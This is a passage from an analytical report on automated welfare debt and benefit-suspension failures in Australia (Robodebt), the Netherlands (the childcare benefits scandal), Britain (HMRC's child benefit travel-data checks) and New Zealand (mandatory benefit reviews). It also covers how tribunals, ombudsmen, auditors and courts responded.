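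If nobody supplied the fortnightly figures, the department could still average the yearly total. Between 2017–18 and 2019–20 it used averaging to calculate roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts. Registered post could confirm that a person had received a letter, but not that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. The manual step could not confirm this either, because the employee who took it did not have to obtain new evidence about the person's pay.

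Glenn had recommended that the letters explain averaging and warn that it might be inaccurate. This would have made the notices fairer, but it would not have made the averaged figures evidence. Glenn also urged the department to contact employers when recipients had tried and failed to get records. The department agreed to all eight of the report's recommendations, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) welcomed "significant progress" on them. Averaging continued for another seven months, until the government accepted legal advice that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

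Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, had ordered many of the repairs. The Royal Commission accepted that he wanted to make the system easier to use, but found that he did nothing about averaging or the reversed burden of proof. He believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to keep both, but he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister.

The repairs also undermined the plan to save staff time. So many people needed to speak to someone that the department hired employees on short contracts and, from 2018, workers from labour-hire companies. The extra staff allowed the department to continue the scheme on a much larger scale. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government counts 220,439 reviews under the original online system, 681,292 under the version that began in early 2017 and 247,459 under another from October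 2018. About 81 per cent of these reviews took place after the department began repairing its letters.

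## The Netherlands: officials who stopped benefits without examining each case

Michigan and Australia used software to do work that staff had done, but in the Netherlands officials took part at every stage of the childcare benefits scandal. They checked the applications a risk model had selected, stopped payments, judged the evidence parents sent in and decided who could repay a debt in affordable instalments. They still demanded that families repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill.

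### A benefit paid in advance

Since 2005, childcare benefit has covered part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the share at 33.3 per cent for families with high incomes and up to 96 per cent for those with low incomes. Parents pay the rest, known in law as their personal contribution.

The benefits department of the tax authority pays the money as an advance and settles the final amount after the year ends. The department had to pay within eight weeks, before it could check a claim, according to a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. In the early years the check could come as much as five years later, because the department lacked an adequate computer system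 until 2011.

The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces part of the scandal to a choice lawmakers made before the first payment. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, recommended a hardship clause that would let the department depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the department to apply the rules mechanically. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add one but never voted on it.

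### How a small gap cost a year's benefit

In 2009 the tax authority was investigating childminding agencies that offered "free" care, for which parents paid little or nothing themselves. It asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could reduce these parents' benefit to zero. The State Advocate advised lowering the benefit instead and assessing each case individually, but called the stricter reading, under which parents would get nothing, "arguable". The department chose the stricter reading and defended it in court, and the Council of State upheld it until October 2019.

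Under this all-or-nothing rule, a parent who had not paid the full contribution lost the benefit for the whole year, including money that had already gone to the childcare provider. The department later applied the rule to administrative errors too, such as a missing signature.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €10,000 a year. The benefit covers 96 per cent, or €9,600, and the family owes the remaining €400 but has proof of paying only €300. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it must repay the full €9,600. If the department based the benefit on the €9,900 in costs that had been paid, the family would be entitled to €9,504 and would repay €96.

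A high-income family with the same costs and the same €100 gap would have received about €3,330, so it would have had to repay at most that amount. Under the rule, families with the lowest incomes therefore had to repay the most for the same mistake.

The department had an argument for being strict. The contribution gives parents a reason to watch the price and the number of hours. If an agency waives it, they have little reason to object when the agency bills for more care than it provides. But many parents did not know that free childcare was against the rules. In 2011 the minister responsible for childcare suggested that parents whom an agency had deceived could sue it, but the best-known of these agencies, De Appelbloesem, had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

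Several people in government saw the problem. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the state secretary for finance, wanted De Appelbloesem's clients to pay only their missing contributions, but changed course after a Council of State ruling. In 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, which would have been €100 in the example. Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the rules, opposed a change. Neither ministry's political leaders pursued it.

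Two professors gave the inquiry different views on whether the department could have been more lenient without a new law. Professor Marseille was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate reduction, while Professor Zijlstra thought the rulings had left the department almost no room. Marseille's view is more persuasive for 2009, when the State Advocate had just recommended a milder reading and the department had not yet asked the judges to approve the harsher one. The cabinet introduced proportionate settlement by decree in December 2019, which suggests that the law had not required the all-or-nothing rule.

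### The risk model

The department began using its risk classification model in 2013. Software calculated a draft award for each application, and once a month it turned the waiting drafts into formal decisions. Before it did so, the model scored the applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores.

The department trained the model on past applications that it had classified as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. The points added up to a score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score.

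Dutch citizenship was one of the indicators. The tax authority said it had used it since 2013, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. An extract from the May 2018 scorecard shows 8 points for one answer and minus 1 for the other. The 8 points presumably went to applicants without Dutch citizenship, since the department's director said that being non-Dutch raised the score. Applicants whose nationality was missing from the files also got 8 points. The director also said that citizenship alone could not produce a high score.

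A foreign applicant's residence status affects their right to the benefit, so the department had a reason to check it. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it gave the same points to a foreign nurse with a valid permit as to someone with no right to live in the country. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that using nationality in this way was unnecessary, unlawful and discriminatory.

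The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. The model did not distinguish between, say, Turkish and German applicants, and it treated Dutch citizens with a second nationality as Dutch. But the defence is weak, because the indicator still separated Dutch citizens from everyone else.

The training method could also have reinforced old habits. If officials had previously checked foreign applicants more strictly, they would have found more of those applicants' mistakes, and the examples of incorrect applications would have included too many from foreigners. In 2018 the department dropped the indicator after training showed that it no longer helped predict errors.

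### What the reviewing official knew

According to the data protection authority, the model sent staff the 100 highest-scoring applications. The department said that, in principle, staff checked every application with a score above 0.8 and filled any remaining places with the next highest. An official could look through the file, telephone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to an office. The official then approved, changed or rejected the application.

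The official could therefore do more than approve the model's choices. But the data protection authority's report supports Amnesty's account that officials did not know the reason for a flag, and the tax authority confirmed this in writing.

If the distance to the childcare provider had raised the score, for example, one phone call might have shown that the parent worked near the provider. An official who did not know why the score was high might instead ask for a range of documents and look for something wrong. Under the all-or-nothing rule, anything wrong could be enough to cancel the benefit.

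Amnesty, citing the data protection authority, describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of benefits, but the authority's report describes a milder effect. It says that selection could hold back a draft decision and so delay the new amount, which the department paid with arrears once an official approved it. A delay can be serious for a family that needs the money for this month's childcare bill, but it is much less severe than the stops that fraud teams ordered for whole groups of parents.

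The model's purpose was also reasonable. The department's director said it wanted to catch mistakes before paying the advances, so that parents would not face large repayments after the year ended. Such a check can prevent debts if officials correct small mistakes instead of treating them as grounds for refusal.

Parents had little chance of discovering how the department had selected them. In July 2017 the tax authority told even the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that this statement was incorrect or incomplete.

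### Stopping payments for a whole group

The department also reached parents through fraud investigations of childcare agencies, regardless of each parent's individual score. In spring 2013 the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect Dutch housing and healthcare benefits. That summer the tax authority set up a team called CAF to pursue "facilitators", people who organised fraud on a large scale.

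A CAF case might begin with a tip from the police or the municipal health service that a childminder's hours were inconsistent, that contracts were incomplete or that several people had logged in from one computer. The team then collected data on the childminding agency's clients. If the benefits department believed there was a risk of fraud, it could stop the payments of every parent in the group, sometimes without warning and in the middle of the year, and staff examined the individual families only afterwards.

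The department had reason to act quickly. The government had complained in 2011 that advances were often very hard to recover, and an agency that invents children or hours can collect a great deal in a few months. But a suspicion about an agency does not show that a particular parent took part. When the department stopped a genuine client's benefit, the parent still had to pay for childcare or stay home from work.

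Senior officials knew that the method would affect innocent people. In 2015 they noted a "dilemma" about the "80% wrong/20% correct" approach and planned to raise it with politicians. The inquiry found no evidence that they did, or that anyone had calculated the percentages. Even if 80 per cent of a group had made false claims, that would have been an excellent reason to question all its members but not to stop everyone's money, since one family in five would have done nothing wrong.

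The Ministry of Social Affairs started a similar project in late 2013 to force poor-quality childminding agencies out of business by stopping the benefits of parents whose records contained errors. The project proposal called these people "parents committing fraud", but also stated that the contracts or timesheets of most agencies contained inaccuracies. The label could therefore apply to an ordinary client of a typical agency.

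Officials also used nationality in these investigations. According to Amnesty, the tax authority responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality by investigating all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory too. Officials searched databases by hand, so they could have done this without the risk model.

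The department was also under financial pressure. From 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, which it had to earn back every year by reducing the benefits it awarded wrongly. Amnesty argues that this rewarded officials for taking back as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. A €9,600 repayment over a €100 gap contributed far more to this target than a €96 correction would have, but the target does not prove that anyone knowingly reclaimed money from innocent parents.

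### The CAF 11 case

In the CAF 11 case, investigators examined a childcare organisation, consulted the tax authority's criminal investigators and the public prosecutors, and found no evidence that it had committed fraud. The department still stopped the benefits of the organisation's clients as a group and demanded money back. A parent who could not produce a single item of evidence might have to repay several years of benefit.

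In March 2017 an internal adviser told the department's managers that they had made errors and should compensate the parents. The managers decided to investigate each parent individually first. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on 232 of the families, but a month later the government told parliament that it had no evidence of unnecessary suffering. Eric Wiebes, then state secretary for finance, later told the inquiry that this answer was "idiotic".

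Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, at first regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. Snel and the head of the tax authority did not realise until June 2019 that officials had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. In November an advisory committee found that the tax authority had shown "institutional bias" in the case. By 24 December, 280 of the 287 parents had received compensation.

That is nearly 98 per cent of the group. They received compensation because of how the department had treated them, whether or not they had been entitled to every euro of their benefit. Some may have made mistakes in their claims, which a fair examination would have corrected.

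### Evidence that did not help

Parents could send in documents and object to a decision, but this rarely protected them, partly because officials did not say clearly what was wrong. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which information was false, or which document was missing, often received no answer. Parents who didn't know whether the problem was a contract, an invoice or a bank transfer could send many documents and still leave out the one officials needed.

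The inquiry found that officials were excessively suspicious when they examined what parents sent in. CAF's weekly reports show that case workers thought it unlikely that a parent had acted in good faith or could prove that an application was in order. Officials who start from that view may treat an incomplete set of documents as confirmation of fraud, when the parent might only have misunderstood the request.

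The Ombudsman pointed out in 2017 that the law required the department to give parents a second chance to supply documents. At first the department did this only in fraud cases and certain intensive checks, and it extended the practice to more cases in 2020. Until then, other parents who misunderstood the first letter might not have got that chance before the decision.

Objections took a long time to resolve, and the officials who handled them were not independent enough of those who had made the original decision. The department's legal adviser, who was supposed to make sure that it applied the law correctly, could not give independent advice either.

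The law put much of the burden of proof on parents. It was reasonable to ask them to account for an advance, because they had applied for the money, were responsible for the accuracy of their applications, and were more likely than the tax authority to have the invoices. But an agency that puts the burden of proof on applicants must tell them what to prove and read their replies. The tax authority could also have asked the childcare provider or checked bank records, although a provider's word would have been worth less if the provider was under suspicion.

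### The label of intent or gross negligence

Parents who had to repay could apply for a personal payment plan with instalments based on their income. After two years they no longer had to make payments, but the tax authority could keep some of their benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt had probably arisen from intent or gross negligence. Parents who were refused had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, so a family that owed €9,600 would have to pay €400 a month. If they failed to pay, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and there was usually no time limit on recovery. The label of intent or gross negligence could also exclude parents from debt counselling.

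Some debts were far larger. *Speech Michiel van Nispen* (2024) quotes Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, a mother who learned from a tax authority letter that she had to repay €125,000. Spread over 24 monthly instalments, that would be about €5,200 a month.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied the label to about 25,000 to 35,000 people. Internal memos from 2019 show that it had rejected around two thirds of requests for a personal plan because of the label, often without a second official looking at the case. A common reason was that the parent had been late to report the end of childcare.

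The government later checked a random sample and found the label unjustified by current standards in 94 per cent of cases. Officials had not recorded a proper reason, had no clear evidence of intent or gross negligence, or had not told the parent the grounds. Because the sample was random, the figure is better evidence about the whole group than Michigan's early reversal rates. It measures how often the authority failed to justify the label, so some of these parents may still have acted dishonestly.

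Amnesty writes that the authority automatically applied the label to people it had marked as fraudsters if they owed more than €3,000. The evidence is less certain than Amnesty suggests. The inquiry had obtained a memo from February 2016 that proposed applying such a rule without any verification, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. In December 2020 the inquiry did not know what had happened to the proposal. A separate memo confirms that the authority used some financial threshold when it applied the label.

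Any threshold of this kind would have made the all-or-nothing rule harsher. In the example, the rule turned the family's €100 mistake into a debt of €9,600. An official might then conclude from the size of the debt that the family had acted deliberately, even though the amount came almost entirely from the department's own rule and was not evidence of the parents' intentions.

### How much harm each route caused

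No published figure shows how many victims were harmed by the risk model and how many by the group investigations. The available numbers suggest that the model caused a smaller share of the financial harm. If it sent staff 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2019, the total would be 8,400. This is a rough estimate, because the department might have checked more in months with many high scores. Officials would also have approved some of these applications, and some families may have appeared more than once. By comparison, the authority labelled at least 25,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, mostly over childcare benefit.

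The all-or-nothing rule began in 2009, and clients of De Appelbloesem were facing large repayments before the department introduced the model. The tax authority says it did not use risk scores to choose CAF cases. It did occasionally look up the scores of an agency's clients after receiving a tip, so the model may have strengthened existing suspicions.

The all-or-nothing rule explains more of the financial damage than either method of selecting parents. Even without the model, the department could have stopped the benefits of an agency's clients and reclaimed whole years of payments. If there had been no group stops, some parents would still have lost a year's benefit after a check of their own application. But if the department had settled benefits in proportion to the costs parents had paid, parents selected by either method would have owed much less.

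The model still mattered because it scored people partly on citizenship, which was wrong even when the only result was a delay. The cabinet admitted in 2021 that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation. Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal, so accounts that blame it for all the harm go further than Amnesty does.

The parliamentary inquiry of 2020 also does not show that the model was harmless, because the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) had left blacklists and risk profiles out of the inquiry's terms of reference. The report therefore concentrates on the law, the group investigations and the treatment of parents. A second inquiry, chaired by Michiel van Nispen, examined more broadly why the scandal had been possible and how the government fights fraud. Its report is the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en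 recht* ("Blind to people and the law") (2024).

Parents whose payments stopped because of the agency they used needed an official to examine their own file before the money stopped, and to make only a small correction for a small mistake. An explanation of each risk score would not have given them this, though it would have helped officials ask better questions.

### Compensation in 2026

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. Amnesty reports that by mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that amount or more. Applications later rose to more than 69,000, and the government's compensation office had assessed all of them by the end of 2025. Recognised victims received an average of €40,400 after this assessment.

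Not all 69,000 applicants were victims, and the office compensated only those it recognised. Even the number of recognised victims may be too high, because the newspaper investigation found that at least 20,000 compensated parents had not been victims. A flat minimum spares parents from proving every loss with papers they may no longer have, but it makes each mistaken recognition expensive. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains the government's answers to parliament's finance committee, which asked, among other things, how often the compensation exceeded the actual damage.

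Some parents lost more than the standard payment covers, such as a home or a job. The government simplified their claims after a committee recommended two routes with a single set of standard amounts (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Parents with complicated losses can ask for an individual calculation. The deadline for these additional claims was 31 March 2026, but another 286 parents applied in the following two months. The government weighs the interests involved before it rejects a late claim. It expects the whole operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion.

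## Britain and New Zealand: a check removed and replies not processed in time

Dutch officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents and examined the families afterwards. In 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, also stopped child benefit before hearing from recipients, although it began to repair the damage within weeks. HMRC had dropped a payroll check that it used in a pilot a year earlier, so comparing the pilot with the 2025 exercise gives a rough idea of how much difference the check made. In New Zealand the failure came at a later step. People returned official forms in 2026, but the agency stopped their payments before processing the replies.

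### The pilot

About 6.9 million British families receive child benefit, which normally requires the claimant to live in the UK. HMRC may have no contact with a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday, so parents who move abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the benefit for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, lists unreported moves abroad among the most common causes of child benefit fraud and error, which cost about £270 million in 2024–25.

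The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, collects passenger details from airlines. For a pilot between March and December 2024, HMRC sent it the details of 200,000 claimants chosen at random. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. It had advised HMRC that travel data could start an enquiry but could not by itself establish where someone lived.

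HMRC removed 79 matches for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced officers then looked up the others in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and tax. If someone had continued working in the UK during or after the supposed absence, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. This check removed 527 people, or 12 per cent of the original matches, before HMRC contacted them.

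HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 people and suspended their payments immediately. It found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 per cent in its other child benefit enquiries. But even with the payroll check, the pilot had suspended payments to the other 1,411 people, who were entitled to the money.

### What HMRC changed in 2025

HMRC had planned to expand the scheme with staff experienced in checking tax credits. When they were not available in time, it used temporary staff. Payroll records take some judgement to interpret, because a pension from a former employer also appears in PAYE and a company director may draw a salary while living abroad. HMRC decided that the check was too complicated for the new staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question,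 attributes the change to a wish to "streamline the process".

Operational, analytical and policy staff made this decision at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official had overall responsibility for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed what would happen to eligible claimants without the check.

The travel data also covered possible absences over five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the rollout had begun. It did plan a third change, a longer form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify people who move there but keep their child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement.

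Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the payments of everyone involved. The travel data was wrong about many of them:

- Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a person who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the UK.
- The data covered only flights. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel appeared to have stayed abroad.
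- People from Northern Ireland could fly out of the UK, return through Dublin and cross the land border without leaving a record of their return.
- Some travel records were incorrect or belonged to another person.
- The five-year period brought in parents who had been abroad before the child in question was born.

In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reports that 744 of the 826 people investigated in Northern Ireland, or 90 per cent, were eligible. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of Marks had told the committee that the pilot probably included only about 140 cases there, which may have been too few to reveal the problem. But if the error rate was close to 90 per cent, 140 cases would have been enough to reveal it, provided HMRC counted them separately.

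### What the payroll check was worth

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using figures from April 2026:

| Result | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

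By late July 2026, HMRC had closed nearly all the rollout cases, finding about 14,400 people eligible and 9,300 ineligible. A National Audit Office summary refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments without warning, but that figure omits the 5,327 people cleared through payroll records, whose payments had also stopped.

HMRC attributes the fall in the ineligible share from 54 to 38 per cent to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The longer travel period may also have brought in more people who had since returned. Dropping the payroll check can't explain the fall, because both columns include the people whom payroll records cleared. The check mattered because of its timing, since it cleared people before their payments stopped in the pilot but afterwards in the rollout.

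HMRC therefore suspended payments to at least 5,327 people when its own records already contained evidence in their favour. The number may be higher, because about 2,500 people had shown they were eligible by the end of October, when HMRC was only just restoring the check, and some of them were probably in the payroll records too. Even if all of them were, more than 6,000 eligible people would still have lost their payments with the check in place. PAYE does not cover the self-employed or parents without a job, who could keep their benefit only if HMRC let them reply before it stopped the money.

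### Why the early figures were wrong

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that it had resumed 17,048 payments by the end of December and had found only 1,109 people non-compliant. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), HMRC later discovered that its data included cases staff had screened but never opened. The corrected end-of-December figures are about 12,800 people eligible, 1,000 ineligible and 10,000 still under enquiry.

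Even the corrected figures were misleading at that point. Of the cases closed by December, 93 per cent had ended in the claimant's favour, but the final share was about 61 per cent. Eligible people had a strong reason to reply quickly and get their money back. Most of the ineligible cases closed in January and February, many probably because the claimant had never replied.

HMRC ended the payments of people who did not respond, so some of the 9,300 may have been entitled to the benefit. Silence was better evidence here than under Robodebt, where letters often went to people who had left the benefit system years earlier. A parent who is still in the UK is likely to notice when the payments stop. But that parent may be ill or unable to collect the documents, and HMRC has already reversed some of these decisions after receiving more evidence.

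### Stopping the money before the reply

HMRC told the auditors that immediate suspension matched its practice in similar small schemes and that the law gave it discretion to do this when someone's eligibility was in doubt. It also took the pilot's 61 per cent as support for the policy. An agency that waits will pay some people who have left the country, and it may struggle to recover the money from abroad.

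But waiting would have cost little. The average family on child benefit has 1.7 eligible children and would receive about £170 a month at 2026–27 rates. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost roughly £1.6 million, while HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Since most of the people HMRC suspended were eligible, each week of suspension also withheld more money from people entitled to it than from people who were not.

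The longer form made it harder to get payments back. It ran to 14 pages and 73 questions, compared with five pages and 14 questions in the pilot, and 27 of the questions were about the claimant's partner. HMRC sent it to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, whether or not the departure agreement could apply to them. HMRC had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists. It could not tell the auditors how many people received the form, but believed they were the majority.

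Calls from claimants rose from about 400 in the week of 22 September to more than 2,100 in the week of 13 October, when HMRC realised it had a problem. The following week it opened another 5,240 enquiries, the most of any week. HMRC tracked the losses it prevented and the ineligible claims it found, but had no targets for how it treated claimants.

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases. By mid-November it had automatically restored and backdated the 5,327 payments. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, an average of about £63.

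### Clearing a person without a finding against them

The payroll check worked even though it was only a second database. The U.S. Department of Labor does not let states establish an overpayment by matching one database against another, but HMRC used its second database to drop cases, which requires much less evidence than establishing an overpayment.

An employer's report that someone was working in Britain in May directly contradicts the idea that they emigrated in March. The lack of such a report is far less informative, because millions of UK residents have no employer. The pilot figures show the difference. HMRC eventually found 54 per cent of all the matches it investigated ineligible. Among those without payroll evidence of UK work, the share was 61 per cent. Not finding someone in PAYE therefore made it only slightly more likely that they had left. (This assumes that the 527 people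 cleared by the check really were eligible, which HMRC did not investigate further.)

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If HMRC wrongly clears someone who works remotely from Spain for a British company, it keeps paying them until a later check finds the mistake. If it wrongly suspends payments to a parent in Belfast, the family loses income immediately and has to prove where it lives. An agency can therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for continuing a payment than for stopping it.

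A second database can clear someone only if it contains evidence about the disputed fact. A payslip from before the trip would not show that the claimant had come back, but records of ferry and rail journeys could, and HMRC added these when it relaunched the scheme in March 2026.

### The relaunch and the savings

Under the new procedure, HMRC checks payroll records before it contacts anyone and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have at least a month to reply, and HMRC suspends payments only if they do not respond. They then have another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC now asks for travel records and bank statements but no longer asks for letters from a school and a doctor. Since April, claimants have been able to send documents online. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

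By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, against 39 per cent in the first rollout, and believes the changes improved the selection of cases. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one excludes people cleared using payroll records before an enquiry began. If the 5,327 people cleared using payroll records are also excluded from the first rollout, its ineligible share rises to about half. Most of the new cases were also still open. The clearest gain so far is that eligible people can keep their benefit while they answer HMRC's questions.

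The scheme still saves a good deal of money, but the £60 million from the first rollout is less than half of the £128 million that HMRC had expected in the first year, mainly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries. HMRC had used the pilot results to forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects at least £3. In September 2026 Marks said that the savings would probably be lower than forecast. HMRC is considering using travel data from a longer period to make up some of the difference, with a safeguard against enquiries into absences that began before the family claimed.

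### New Zealand's annual reviews

A law passed in 2025 requires New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development to review people on certain payments, including those for disability and housing costs, at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry does not need a data match or any suspicion to start a review. Reviews under the law began in March 2026 and will cover about 330,000 people a year. Each person receives a form with some of their details already filled in, corrects anything that has changed and returns the form.

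Work and Income, the ministry's benefits service, explains in *Confirming your circumstances* which steps are automatic. If someone returns the form online and reports no changes, software can process it. Staff must handle paper forms and any form that reports a change. If the person does not respond by the due date, payments stop automatically.

Staff guidance in Work and Income's *Review of decision for Mandatory Reviews* describes using automated decisions to continue a benefit when the person still qualifies. As with the British payroll check, the software settles simple cases in the person's favour. The automatic suspension, however, does not depend on any finding that the person is ineligible. For most people who replied, a member of staff had to act before the due date to prevent the suspension.

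### Replies that staff could not process in time

The ministry had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change. Around 80 per cent did, so staff had to handle nearly two and a half times as many forms reporting changes as planned. Only about 46 per cent of forms were returned online, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article about the ministry's internal review.

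Suppose an office can process 400 forms a week but receives 800, and payments stop five weeks after each form goes out. The backlog grows by a week's work every week. After five weeks, a new reply has to wait five weeks to be processed, so even someone who answers on the day the form arrives will lose their payment because staff didn't reach the reply in time.

The ministry's backlog had this effect on 14,450 people. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) counts 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and 11,990 who received supplementary help, with average arrears of NZ$140. The total is equal to about a tenth of the roughly 137,000 reviews carried out by September. Some people got their assistance back before the next payment was due and lost nothing. Others waited much longer, and one person on a main benefit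 was owed almost NZ$3,000. The ministry has paid the arrears but says the law does not allow it to pay compensation.

Two problems with automatic e-mails added to staff workloads. After a system update, a fault stopped people from receiving alerts about new letters in their online accounts, so more of them telephoned. The system still sent e-mails warning people that their payments would stop. The Public Service Association's *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a trade union statement, quotes the review's finding that these warnings led more people to contact staff who were already overloaded.

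The union blames the delay on the government's decision to cut more than 700 of the ministry's jobs, almost 10 per cent of its workforce. The cuts probably made it harder to assign staff to the backlog. But 10 per cent more staff would not have covered a workload more than twice as large as expected, so the ministry's underestimate better explains most of the delay.

The ministry had already known that it could not easily tell who had replied. In May 2025, shortly before the new law passed, a member of the public asked how it avoided suspending people who had returned their forms on time. The Ministry of Social Development (2025) answered in June that it had no system for tracking returned forms and no official advice on preventing such suspensions. It refused to say how often such suspensions happened because staff would have had to read individual files.

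The same gap made the problem hard to measure a year later. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that the prime minister and the responsible minister assured Parliament in August that the reviews had not wrongly cut any main benefits. Within days the ministry confirmed that the reviews had wrongly cut some, but it could not say how many people were affected. Staff went through about 51,000 files one by one to find out.

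The review also found an unrelated error in the law. People on a state or veteran's pension could lose their Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating costs, if they did not complete a review in time. The government had never intended this, but the ministry had left the necessary exemption out of the legislation. The error affected 16,270 people. Faster processing would not have protected those who never returned the form. A staff member questioned the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. In the meantime, staff and claimants who raised the issue were told that the system was working as the law required.

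The review recommended correcting the law, monitoring new systems more closely after launch, and having someone independent challenge workload forecasts. Better forecasts should make backlogs less common, but any forecast can be wrong. A more reliable safeguard would be to record each form when it arrives and keep paying until someone has processed it. The ministry could still suspend payments to people who send back a blank form or ignore a request for missing details.

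HMRC's new procedure is closer to this because it suspends payments when a claimant does not respond, even if staff have not finished reading the replies they already have.

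## What appeals, ombudsmen, auditors and courts caught

HMRC and New Zealand's ministry began to repair their mistakes within months. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, wrong decisions piled up for years, even though people appealed and outside bodies investigated. Most of these bodies noticed that something was wrong, but few could change a decision that nobody had brought to them, and agencies seldom applied one person's result to everyone else.

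| Check | First finding or filing | What it corrected | When the practice ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal | 2016 | Single debts | November 2019 |
| Australian Ombudsman | April 2017 | Letters and procedures | November 2019 |
| Australian Federal Court | Cases filed February and June 2019 | The whole method | November 2019 |
| Dutch Ombudsman | August 2017 | Nothing at first | October 2019 |
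| Dutch Council of State | October 2019 | The all-or-nothing rule | October 2019 |
| Michigan appeals | While the system ran | Single fraud findings | August 2015 |
| Michigan federal lawsuit | April 2015 | Old and future fraud findings | August 2015 |
| Michigan's Auditor General | April 2016 | Notices and investigations | August 2015 |

### Australian appeals that changed one debt at a time

Australians could dispute a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that the government replaced in 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that a tribunal member takes the place of the original official, hears any new evidence and makes a fresh decision. Review is free for welfare cases and fairly quick, with the typical case against Services Australia taking 16 weeks in the year before the tribunal was replaced.

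On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that he ruled against averaged debts four more times that year. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal doubted a debt because of averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method.

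The Department of Human Services could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions, but never did. The first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its rulings, so other recipients and their lawyers could not learn that the argument had worked.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read the March ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her branch had nevertheless summarised it. By May 2017 the department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had a list of such cases, with a note that there were no grounds to appeal this one, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Bundy accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting that Carney was right, but her department did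 not apply his reasoning to anyone else.

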